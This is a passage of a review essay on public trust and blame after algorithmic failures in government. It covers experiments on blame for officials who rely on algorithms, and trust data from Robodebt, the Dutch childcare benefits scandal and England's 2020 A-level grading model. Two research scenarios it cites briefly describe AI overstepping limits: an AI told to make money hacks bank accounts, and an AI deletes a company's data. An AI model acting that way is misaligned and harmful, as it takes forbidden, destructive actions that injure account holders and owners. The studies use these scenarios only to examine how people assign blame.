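Distrust does not necessarily spread to everyone and everything involved in a task. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician performing an ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg. The technician made two errors in some versions and none in others. Depending on the version, the technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI system to check it, or worked while the AI monitored the scan automatically. The technician corrected every error, so every scan succeeded.

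Kim and colleagues combined these results with data from an earlier study of academic advising, for a total of 323 participants. Errors by the technician or adviser lowered all eight ratings of that expert, including trust and willingness to use the same expert again. Among the 219 people who had seen an AI system involved, the expert's errors did not significantly change any of the three ratings of trust in the AI, or trust in the expert and the AI as a team.

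This fits the idea that people distrust whoever made the mistake. But the AI never made an error, and in the failure versions it corrected the human's errors, so participants had good reason to keep trusting it. The study did not include the opposite case, in which an AI fails and a human catches the mistake. It also did not test whether the loss of trust in the expert was significantly larger than any loss of trust in the AI. So it cannot show that distrust spreads more easily from machines than from people.

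The AI may even have improved the technician's reputation. In the medical study, participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked it for help and 4.61 when the technician used only the book. The advising study showed no such pattern. If the effect is real, a reliable system could raise trust in the staff who work with it.

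The scan always succeeded despite the expert's errors, and trust in the team of expert and AI did not detectably fall. The scan's success may be the most relevant detail for public bodies. By contrast, when a benefits agency wrongly takes someone's tax refund, no part of the agency has caught the mistake in time, so people have more reason to distrust the whole agency as well as the program or official that made the error.

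### When generalizing is reasonable

Longoni and colleagues suggest that people may be wrong to treat government algorithms as alike. According to a 2020 report they cite, federal agencies built such systems themselves or bought them from various contractors, so any two systems were unlikely to be similar. MiDAS was also unlikely to resemble other systems, because it ran on rules specific to one state's agency.

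That description fits tools built on large language models less well. Biswas and colleagues point out that people now use the same models for writing, planning, finding information and making decisions. Two agencies may give their chatbots different names and instructions but build both on the same model. A fault in that model could then affect both agencies, even if they have had no contact with each other.

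A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10 percent of government systems have a serious fault, and a reader learns that one particular system does. Let *s* be the probability that a second system shares the faulty part, and assume that the part causes trouble wherever an agency uses it. The probability that the second system is also faulty is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.10

If the two systems have nothing in common, *s* is 0 and the probability stays at 10 percent. It rises to 19 percent if *s* is 0.1 and to 55 percent if *s* is 0.5. A reader who does not know which model an agency uses has to guess *s*, and even a small value justifies some additional doubt. An agency could reduce that doubt by showing that its system does not contain the faulty part. If the system does contain it, the claim that "our system is different", which worked well in the experiment, would be misleading.

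Systems can also share a fault without sharing software. MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt were separate programs in different countries, but both relied on averaging people's income over time. Someone who had learned what went wrong in one would have been right to worry about the other. But the averaging problem gives little reason to distrust a program that reads handwritten addresses, even if news reports call all of these systems AI.

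The same reasoning applies to people, because caseworkers in one office share rules, training and managers. Michigan's investigators worked from the same rules as the computer. A reader who treats a clerk's error as a purely personal failing may therefore generalize too little. This excessive leniency toward humans could explain part of the gap between algorithms and humans in the experiments.

A failure is often better evidence about the same agency's next system than about systems in other states, because the same organization will specify, buy and test the next one. Workers who doubt that Michigan's agency has changed how it sets and checks its rules since MiDAS have reason to be wary of its new MiUI platform, even if they don't think all algorithms are alike.

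## Who is blamed when an official relied on a machine

People who hear about a failure may want someone to answer for it, whether or not they would trust the agency's next system. A caseworker who makes a mistake alone is the obvious person to blame, but when an official approves a program's recommendation, the public could blame the official, the agency, the program or the company that sold it. Legal scholars worry that officials will use this uncertainty to escape responsibility.

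### The algorithm as a shield

Following a program's recommendation may seem safer to an official, even one who doubts it, because they can blame the program if the recommendation is bad. If they overrule it and turn out to be wrong, they have to explain why they ignored it.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Harry Surden, who imagines a judge releasing a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can cite the seemingly precise number that the judge ignored. Surden fears a "subtle shifting of accountability for the decision away from the judge". Because private companies develop many of these programs, accountability may also shift from the public to the private sector.

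Judges seem to follow a machine's advice. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky by Alex Albright, who found that in borderline cases a lenient recommendation raised the likelihood of a lenient decision by about 50 percent. Albright suggests that judges expect to receive less of the blame if things go wrong after they follow a recommendation. They might also simply find the advice useful. Even if judges expect this protection, the public may still blame them.

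### The judge and the drunk driver

Ozer and colleagues tested public reaction with a scenario much like Surden's. A judge had to decide whether to jail a repeat drunk driver or grant probation. In every version, the judge granted probation, and the driver then caused another accident that killed a pedestrian.

Each participant read one of seven versions. In one, the judge decided alone. In the other six, the judge had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge agreed with, or prison, which the judge overruled. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

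The first study combined two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, chosen to represent the U.S. population. Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the judge had an algorithm's advice than when the judge decided alone, whether the judge followed the advice or overruled it. If the legal scholars were right, blame should have fallen when the judge followed the algorithm and risen when the judge overruled it. Blame rose by about 9 percent of the scale (roughly 0.8 points) when the judge agreed with the algorithm and 6 percent (roughly 0.5 points) when the judge overruled it. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects. All the effects were small (d between 0.16 and 0.28), and they did not change how likely people were to vote for the judge.

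Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. They rated each party separately, so blaming one did not require blaming another less, as it would have if they had been dividing a fixed total of blame.

The second study used a third representative sample, of 1,423 people, and only three versions, in which the judge decided alone, agreed with the algorithm or overruled it. Participants again blamed the judge slightly more in both versions with an algorithm, but the differences were not statistically significant. The two studies are therefore good evidence that the algorithm did not reduce blame for the judge, but weak evidence that it increased it.

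Officials who fear being blamed for overruling an algorithm may still be right about part of the public. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted experts least. But only a minority trusted experts enough to blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm than for deciding alone.

The judge's error was a false negative, whereas benefits scandals mostly involve false positives, so people may take a different view of an official who approved a false accusation.

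### An abdicated duty

Following advice might increase blame because people think the official has handed over their own job. In the second study, Ozer and colleagues asked participants whose evaluation the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. When the judge had agreed with the algorithm, participants were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who said so blamed the judge more. In written comments, they stressed that judges "hold the office". An official who tells such people "the computer recommended it" is admitting to what they object to.

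This belief statistically accounted for about 66 percent of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm, but that effect was very small, less than 2 percent of the blame scale. Participants also answered after learning of the pedestrian's death, when it was easy to think the judge should have been more careful. Ozer and colleagues warn that the result is not very robust.

They conclude that officials must be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them. An explanation from the program itself may not help. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that simple explanations from an AI system did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. If the explanation was openly discriminatory, people blamed the developers and users more, but not the system.

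### Cases in which a machine reduces blame

Other experiments suggest that relying on a machine can reduce blame. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed government authorities less for an administrative error if AI had made the decision or assisted with it. Participants assigned more blame when they had information about how deserving the victims were, so a news story about a sympathetic victim might offset some of that reduction.

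*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concerns decisions that suggested racial bias in courts, hiring, admissions and health care. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed. Advice from another person had about the same effect.

The kind of wrongdoing may explain why advice reduced responsibility here but did not help the judge in the drunk-driving case. A decision that looks racist makes people question the decision-maker's motives, and advice from someone else offers a more innocent explanation. Nobody would suspect the judge of wanting a pedestrian to die, so he had no suspected bad motive that the advice could explain away. This may not account for the Chinese results, which concerned administrative errors, but those participants were judging authorities,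 while the American participants were judging an individual with a personal duty to decide.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence about motive. In one of its eight studies, 770 people read that a technology company hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist gave women lower ratings. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist (d = 0.42). Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

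Outrage at the company followed a different pattern in another study, in which 458 people rated their outrage before and after learning of the discrimination. It rose from 24 to 65 if the company used an algorithm and from 11 to 60 if it used a specialist. The increase was smaller for the algorithm, but outrage ended up no lower because people already disliked the company's use of an algorithm.

The evidence on motive is also mixed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing.

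Companies may also suffer less after an algorithm's error than after an employee's. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) told some of their 403 participants that an investment company had lost customers' money through an error by an algorithm or by a financial manager. Attitudes toward the company averaged 4.55 after the algorithm's error and 3.63 after the manager's, where higher is more favorable (d of about 0.55). Participants who read about no error rated the company similarly whether it used algorithms or employees. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they think it is less able to intend and to act.

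### The difference between blame and expectation

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that people often lose more trust after a machine's error than after a person's. Much of the conflict disappears if blame and trust are separate judgments, since blame concerns who is culpable for a past event and trust depends on what people expect to happen next.

Suppose a caseworker rejects honest claims out of spite and the agency fires them. People will blame the caseworker severely but have little reason to expect more such rejections. Now suppose a program rejects honest claims because of a flawed rule that nobody noticed. Nobody meant harm, but the program will keep rejecting claims until someone changes the rule. An applicant could forgive the agency for this second failure and still want to avoid dealing with it.

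Some experiments found both reactions in the same people. In a study by Renier and colleagues, participants found an algorithm's error less acceptable than a person's but blamed the algorithm less. In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?*, participants expected algorithms to be less accurate but held the human less responsible when an algorithm was involved.

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the evidence closest to public administration. In this survey experiment by the research organization RAND, 5,000 Americans read about an unemployed person who was entitled to benefits but whose claim the state denied after either an AI algorithm or agency officials flagged it as potentially fraudulent. The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with each criticism.

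| Criticism of the process | AI flagged the claim | Officials flagged the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It was unfair | 70 | 42 |
| It may make too many incorrect decisions | 72 | 56 |
| It is not transparent | 60 | 46 |
| It may be biased against certain groups | 47 | 44 |

People expected more errors from the algorithm, but the difference in expected bias (last row) was not statistically significant. Of the four criticisms, bias is the closest to an accusation of wrongdoing, so the pattern fits the distinction between expectation and blame. Some participants had first read about an algorithm rejecting a job applicant, which made them harsher. Among those who had first read about human recruiters instead, the gap in perceived unfairness was still 25 percentage points.

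The distinction explains attitudes toward programs better than attitudes toward the organizations that use them. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi asked participants whether the investment company was of high quality and whether it was beneficial or harmful. Those ratings should partly reflect what people expect from the company, yet they were more favorable after an algorithm's error than after a person's. Renier and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of error in whether people would keep using a company. Neither result suggests that people avoid an organization more because a machine made the mistake. None of these experiments asked the same people both how much they blamed a public agency and whether they would depend on it again.

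If an agency ignored warnings about its program, people can blame it for carelessness and, for the same reason, reasonably expect it to be careless again.

The two may differ most on human supervision. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi advise companies to publicize technological supervision of an algorithm, because consumers then react less negatively to a failure. When the supervision is human, Srinivasan says in *Sorry, Siri* (Brooks), "it may be wiser to not publicize it". But in the experiments on transference, people expected fewer errors when a human made the final decision. A human reviewer may therefore reassure people before a failure and give them someone to blame afterwards. An agency that kept quiet about its reviewers might avoid some of that blame, but it would lose the reassurance.

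### Vendors

An agency that buys its software can try to blame the seller, and people do care who built it. In another study by Bigman and colleagues, 783 people read about discriminatory hiring at Amazon. Their outrage at the algorithm's behavior averaged 5.83 out of 7 if its outside developer had a reputation for treating women badly, 5.52 if they were told nothing about the developer, and 4.96 if the developer was known for treating women well. Choosing a reputable vendor might thus soften the reaction to a failure, at least when the complaint is about discrimination.

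These ratings are about the program's behavior, so they do not show whether people blamed Amazon less. Lima and colleagues found that people put a lot of blame on both the developers and the users of a harmful AI system. This suggests that people may blame a vendor and still blame the institution that used its system. A direct test would describe the same failure at two agencies, one that bought its program and one that built it, and compare how much people blamed each agency.

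Agencies can drop a vendor after a controversy, but they still have to answer for having chosen its program. Ozer and colleagues note that some U.S. jurisdictions ended or declined contracts for COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and PredPol, which identifies areas for extra policing.

Newer AI systems could make blame harder to assign because they choose their own methods. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user told an AI system to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. An official who gave a harmless instruction might also be blamed less than the AI, though the scenario did not involve a public body.

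### What people expect from courts

A program cannot pay compensation or appear as a defendant, so a court has to assign its share of the fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, such as an AI system deleting a company's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

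The jurors then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again. Three of them had given identical first answers, shown here in percent.

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, revised | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, revised | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, revised | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

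Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the deployer, and Juror B spread it in proportion to the original shares. Juror C gave the deployer less fault than before and the victim much more. If a court deducted the victim's share from a $100,000 loss, the victim would receive $90,000 under Juror A's answer and $75,000 under Juror C's.

In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Much of this was proportional, as with Juror B, but in 27 percent the victim or user received more than a proportional share. None of the cases involved a government agency, so the result for an agency would depend on its role. If it offered the public a chatbot, it would be the deployer, and citizens might take some of the blame. If its official used a purchased tool to decide someone's claim, the official would be the user and might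 receive more blame.

The legal standard also matters. In a study of 225 men by Bigman and colleagues, support for holding a company liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a person had. The lawsuit in the study alleged intentional discrimination, so doubts about whether an algorithm can be prejudiced were relevant. Claimants who sue over a lack of notice, as those in Michigan did, do not have to prove that anyone was prejudiced.

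People seem willing to challenge a machine's decision. Treyger and colleagues asked participants what they would do if the state had wrongly denied their unemployment claim. Among those who thought the process was unfair, 87 percent said they would probably complain or appeal if an algorithm had flagged the claim, compared with 80 percent if officials had. More people thought the process was unfair when an algorithm was used. Of everyone who read the algorithm version, about 61 percent both thought the process was unfair and expected to complain or appeal, compared with 33 percent of those who read the version with officials. Fewer people would actually complain, since a real appeal takes effort.

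Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between the developers and deployers of automated systems according to how much each contributed. The law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that these systems materially influenced. Under such a law, an agency that had set the faulty rules itself, as Michigan's did, could not expect its vendor to bear most of the fault.

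## What happened to trust after real government failures

In most experiments on AI failures, people read a short story and rate their trust a few minutes later. Real failures last longer and compete with other news. Three of the best known are Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the grades that a statistical model gave English school-leavers in 2020. Each involved a policy that produced wrong or arbitrary decisions in large numbers, rather than a single isolated mistake. Officials defended these policies despite warnings, for years in Australia and the Netherlands and for days in England.

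National surveys mostly measure the reactions of people the failure did not directly affect. Robodebt's roughly 433,000 victims made up about 2 percent of Australian adults. Even if all of them had trusted the government before the failure and none did afterwards, national trust would have fallen by only about 2 percentage points. By 2025 the Dutch state had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, which is about 0.3 percent of adults, or three people in a survey of 1,000. Any larger fall in trust would have to come from people who had only heard about the failure.

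### Robodebt

Centrelink pays Australia's pensions, unemployment benefits and family payments. From 2015, the department that ran it compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the department spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. As in Michigan, averaging could make people who had worked for only part of the period appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits, so they received bills for money they had been entitled to.

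The Robodebt scheme began as a small trial in which staff handled the cases. In 2016 the department moved the process online, dropped most of the staff checks and went from sending about 20,000 letters a year to about 20,000 a week. People had to find payslips from years earlier to show that they owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

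Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Newspapers began to report wrongful debts in December 2016, and ministers replied that the system was working. In 2017 members of an appeals tribunal started to reject averaged debts. The department did not appeal, but it kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then ministers and officials had defended the scheme for almost three years since the first bad publicity.

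Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them.

### Trust in Centrelink

Australia has unusually detailed data on trust in individual agencies. The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) runs a national survey of trust in federal services, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) used to run. Respondents who used a service in the past year say whether they agree that it is trustworthy, and all respondents say whether they trust Australian public services in general.

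The table shows the share who agreed at least somewhat, from APSC's *Trust in Australian public services* (2023). The numbers of Centrelink users come from APSC's *Trust in Australian public services Technical Appendix 2024-2025* (2025). Years are financial years ending in June.

| Year | Trust public services in general | Trust Centrelink | Centrelink users surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58% | 54% | 2,094 |
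| 2020 | 59% | 57% | 1,971 |
| 2021 | 64% | 67% | 3,719 |
| 2022 | 61% | 63% | 3,317 |
| 2023 | 61% | 63% | 3,350 |

None of these measurements predates the scheme. The survey's first pilot was in November 2018 and its first full wave in March 2019, more than two years after the letters began going out in large numbers. The 54 percent in 2019 may be the low point after a steep fall, or Centrelink may always have scored about that, since welfare agencies decide whether people in difficulty get money and often disappoint them. The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people and had no part in Robodebt, also scored 54 percent in 2019, though only 211 of its users answered.

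Trust in Centrelink then rose while the scheme was collapsing. With samples of this size, chance could just about explain the 3-point rise in 2020, but not the 10-point rise in 2021. This timing does not fit a simple account in which scandal lowers trust. On May 29, 2020, the government promised to refund hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. In the June 2020 wave, trust in public services in general was 65 percent, after never exceeding 59 percent in the four earlier waves, according to PM&C's *Trust in Australian public services* (2022).

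PM&C linked the rise to the support the government introduced during the pandemic. Trust in most services peaked in 2021, but Centrelink gained more than most, rising 10 points compared with 4 for all services together. It was paying much more generous benefits at the time, and many people who had just lost their jobs were dealing with it for the first time. Some of the gain may have come from these new users rather than from existing users who had changed their minds.

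The survey year that ended in June 2023 offers a better test of how publicity affects trust. The royal commission held all its public hearings that year, and for months Australians could watch officials and former ministers explain why they had kept an unlawful scheme going. Trust in Centrelink was 63 percent, the same as the year before. The hearings may have told users little they did not already believe. They may also have lowered trust for a few weeks, which an annual average would hide, or better service may have offset the damage. But the figures rule out a large and lasting fall in trust among Centrelink's users during the scheme's most thorough public examination.

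Centrelink ranked last for trust among the 17 services in APSC's 2023 results, but this is weak evidence about the effect of Robodebt, although Government News reported that "Robodebt-battered Centrelink" was, unsurprisingly, the least trusted. The next lowest, the employment department and the child support program, scored 66 percent for trust, and only 198 people had rated the employment department. Centrelink also serves more people who are struggling, who tend to rate every service lower. APSC estimated satisfaction with each service as if all services had users with the same average life satisfaction and trust in other people. Centrelink's satisfaction score rose from 63 to 66 percent and the foreign affairs department's fell from 76 to 72, which cut the gap between them from 13 points to 6. APSC did not adjust the trust scores, but they are usually close to the satisfaction scores.

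There is also little sign that distrust spread through the organization. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, also runs Medicare, the public health insurance program, and 79 percent of Medicare's users trusted it in 2023. The tax office had supplied the income data for Robodebt, and 81 percent of its users trusted it. Both figures might have been higher without the scandal, but people seem to have judged each service largely by their own dealings with it rather than judging all government computer systems together.

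Low trust did not stop people from using public services. In 2023, 73 percent of people who distrusted the services had used one in the past year, compared with 72 percent of those who trusted them. Those who distrusted the services were more likely to need money. Use was lowest, at 63 percent, among people who neither trusted nor distrusted them.

### The Australian recovery

APSC has since changed its scale, so earlier scores, including Centrelink's 63 percent, cannot be compared directly with later ones. Until 2023 people could "somewhat agree" that a service was trustworthy, and APSC counted them as trusting it. The new scale doesn't have that option, so more people choose the neutral answer. APSC's *Trust in Australian public services* (2024) reported general trust at 58 percent, unchanged from the year before, because the 61 percent published in 2023 becomes 58 percent on the new scale.

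General trust then rose to 62 percent, according to APSC's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025). On a common scale, this was 4 points higher than two years earlier, although the figure published then, on a different scale, was 61 percent. Trust, satisfaction or both rose by more than 5 points for five of the 15 agencies, including Centrelink. In a more detailed set of questions, 65 percent of Centrelink's users were satisfied with it, compared with 56 percent for the disability scheme and 55 percent for child support.

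The true improvement may have been larger. In September 2024 APSC changed its list of services to make it easier for people to find the ones they had used, and the number who rated Centrelink rose from 3,917 to 6,258. APSC suspects that the extra respondents had weaker opinions, which would have held the scores down.

People whose trust in public services had risen over the previous year mostly mentioned shorter waits, better digital services, clearer communication and more helpful staff. A 51-year-old woman in regional Victoria said that Centrelink used to give her different information every time she dealt with it, and that she could now book a phone call instead of waiting on hold. These answers concern ordinary service, not the handling of Robodebt. It is unclear from the survey whether good service can rebuild trust after a scandal or whether the scandal was never the main reason for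 most people's low trust.

An international survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) shows a similar recovery. The share of Australians with high or moderately high trust in the national government rose from 38 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, according to the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC). A government press release, *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust in Australia's Public Institutions*, gives 51 percent for 2025, compared with an OECD average of 40 percent. The release refers to trust in public institutions, but it gives the same 38 percent for 2021, which suggests that both sources use the same measure.

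Trust in government thus rose by 13 points over the years in which Australians learned the most about Robodebt. They had also elected a new government in May 2022, which set up the royal commission. In PM&C's *Release of Trust in Australian Public Services Survey Results*, the minister responsible, Patrick Gorman, spoke of "a fresh start" after Robodebt. Voters could blame the previous government for the scheme and still trust the current one. The press releases come from politicians who benefit from that contrast, but the survey figures do not depend on them.

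All these figures probably miss some of the angriest people, such as Robodebt victims who no longer answer official letters. APSC recruits its respondents from an online panel whose members answer surveys in English for small rewards. It acknowledges in its 2023 report that some people distrust government too much to take part.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit toward the cost of childcare. To decide which applications to check, the office used a model that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority had ruled in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

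The model selected parents for scrutiny, but other decisions ruined them financially. Under the office's all-or-nothing rule, parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Staff also treated whole groups as suspects and stopped payments to every client of a childminding agency. A better model would only have changed which families went through this process. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee held ministers, the tax office, parliament and the courts responsible in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The country's highest administrative court had upheld the rule until October 2019.

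The cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021, a few weeks after the committee's report. In *De laag-vertrouwensamenleving* ("The low-trust society"), Engbersen and colleagues (2021) found that trust in the national government fell from 69 percent in April 2020 to 29 percent in September 2021. There are several reasons not to attribute this 40-point drop to the scandal.

Trust in government was unusually high in the first weeks of the pandemic, when people in many countries rallied behind their leaders. Schraff (2021), in *Political Trust During the Covid-19 Pandemic*, used a Dutch survey from March 2020 to show that political trust rose as infections spread. Much of that gain would have disappeared even without a scandal.

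Many other events happened between the two measurements. The Netherlands had a long second lockdown, and a curfew that set off riots in January 2021. In April Prime Minister Mark Rutte barely survived a vote of no confidence after wrongly denying that he had discussed a future post for Pieter Omtzigt, one of the members of parliament who had exposed the benefits scandal. That summer the government reopened nightclubs and closed them again two weeks later as infections soared. By September the parties still had not formed a new cabinet after the March election.

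The election is evidence against a collapse in trust caused mainly by the scandal. It took place only two months after the cabinet resigned, yet Rutte's party won 34 seats, one more than in 2017, and the four parties in that cabinet together went from 76 to 78. Many voters did not punish the governing parties, though they may still have cared about the scandal, since people can vote for a party they do not much trust.

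The scandal may also have damaged trust more slowly. The row about Omtzigt's future mattered mainly because he had become famous for exposing the scandal, and later controversies may have seemed more serious to people who remembered it. If so, the pandemic, the scandal and the failed cabinet talks reinforced one another, and the 40 points cannot be divided among them.

The question is also about "the government" as a whole, so it doesn't isolate trust in the tax office. Someone who lost faith in Rutte over the curfew could give the same answer as someone horrified by the treatment of the parents. To measure damage to the agency, researchers would have to compare trust in the tax office with trust in a similar agency that had no scandal, both before and after 2019.

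### The A-level grades of 2020

A-levels are the exams that decide which university most English 18-year-olds can attend. The government canceled them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. About 38 percent of the teachers' grades were an A or A*, the top two grades, compared with about 25 percent of exam results in 2019.

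The education secretary had instructed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to prevent such a jump. For most classes, Ofqual's model ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rankings of students. It calculated how many students at each school should receive each grade, using the school's results from the previous three years and adjusting for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in order of rank. If the calculation allowed two A* grades in a class of 20, the top two students received them and the third could not, however good that student was.

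The model relied on teachers' grades for groups of five or fewer students, because past results are a poor guide to how so few students will perform. Small groups were more common at private schools, whose share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. The model's design therefore favored some of the most privileged students, although nobody intended it to.

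When the results came out on August 13, about 39 percent, or some 280,000, were lower than the teacher's grade, most by one grade. Teachers had clearly overestimated many students, so not every reduction was a mistake. Like Michigan's reversed fraud findings, the 280,000 grades are best read as decisions that the state could not justify to the person concerned. Neither the student nor Ofqual could show how the student would have done in the exam.

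Officials had plenty of warning. The Royal Statistical Society offered expert help in April, but its experts would not accept Ofqual's confidentiality terms. A parliamentary committee raised concerns about fairness in July. Scotland abandoned a similar system on August 11, two days before the English results. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, still ruled out any change on August 15, then gave in on August 17 and let students keep their teachers' grades if these were higher. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had done roughly what ministers asked for.

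The following month, BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, published a YouGov poll of about 2,000 adults. Fifty-three percent said they trusted no organization to use algorithms to make decisions about them, and only 7 percent trusted the education sector to do so. BCS attributed the result to the exams crisis. But nobody had asked the same question in July, so the poll has the same weakness as the transference experiments. Many of the 53 percent may have felt that way before the crisis.

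Ofqual had surveyed confidence in A-levels every year since long before 2020, so it has the earlier measurements that Australia and the BCS poll lack. But its surveys cannot isolate the effect of the model. By the next survey, the model's grades counted only if they were higher than the teacher's, and students had received the most generous results on record. Respondents who had lost confidence might have been thinking of the model, the reversal or the inflated grades that followed.

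The effect on policy is clearer. When the government canceled exams again in January 2021, Williamson said it would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, concluded in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that it would always have been very difficult for any such model to win public confidence in the circumstances. Nobody used the model again, so it could not regain trust through a run of good results.

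### Ordinary political scandals

If AI scandals are unusually damaging to trust, they should reduce it more than scandals about bribes or hypocrisy do. Research on bribery and hypocrisy scandals is older and in some cases better, because a few researchers happened to be measuring trust when the news broke.

*The corrosive effect of corruption on trust in politicians* (Ares and Hernández, 2017) draws on a large survey that was already under way in Spain in January 2013, when a newspaper published what appeared to be records of secret payments to leaders of the ruling party. People interviewed after the story trusted politicians less than people interviewed shortly before it. Since the two groups differed mainly in the date of their interview, the scandal is the most likely cause.

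Britain had a comparable case, with no algorithm involved, three months before the exam results. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England with his family during lockdown. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) analyzed repeated surveys of some 40,000 people. Confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell sharply in England within days, but there was no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own governments. The government had therefore already lost a good deal of trust before the exam failure, and a survey from August 2020 would have had to separate the effects of the two events.

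Both cases concern trust in politicians or the government of the day, which seems to suffer most of the damage. *The impact of political scandals on political support* (Maier, 2011) reports an experiment in which reading about scandals lowered support for politicians and parties but not for political institutions or democracy. *The Aftermath of Political Scandals* (von Sikorski, 2018) reviewed 78 studies and found that scandals consistently harmed the politicians involved, but the evidence on wider political trust was mixed.

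The Australian figures fit this pattern. People had little trust in the service that sent the bills but high trust in Medicare and the tax office, and trust in government rose after voters replaced the government responsible. The pandemic is enough to explain much of the fall in Dutch trust, though the figures could suggest worse damage. None of the three cases gives good reason to think that an AI scandal damages an institution more than an ordinary scandal of the same size.

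There could still be a difference that these surveys did not measure. If the transference experiments generalize, people will become warier of other algorithms, and APSC's yearly question about an agency as a whole would not measure that. Williamson's promise to trust teachers is consistent with this prediction, but it is only evidence of what a minister thought the public wanted to hear.

Agency failures also differ from personal scandals in ways that have little to do with AI. A party can drop a corrupt leader, and voters can remove a government, but the agency remains and the same people must keep dealing with it. An election could partly settle the political side of the Robodebt scandal, but not the administrative side.

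### The first error and the years of denial

A person who distrusts Centrelink because of Robodebt might object to the averaging, to the years ministers spent defending it, or to both. The table compares how long each method stayed in use after it drew serious public criticism.

| Case | Early public criticism | End of the disputed method | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | News reports, December 2016 | November 2019 | About 35 months |
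| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | October 2019 | About 26 months |
| A-level grades | Results day, August 13, 2020 | August 17, 2020 | 4 days |

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to measure trust before the error was known, after it was known but before officials had responded, and after the denial. Nobody did this in any of the three countries. Comparing the short English denial with the longer ones does not separate the effects either, because the failures differed in almost every other way. A lost university place is a different harm from a false debt, and students got their grades back within the week.

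In the nuclear plant experiment that Eiser and White describe, people's trust depended more on whether managers had been open than on whether they had judged the danger correctly. If that applies to benefits agencies, the years of denial could have damaged trust more than the original mistake did. But participants read about a single event, not about an institution that repeated an error while defending it.

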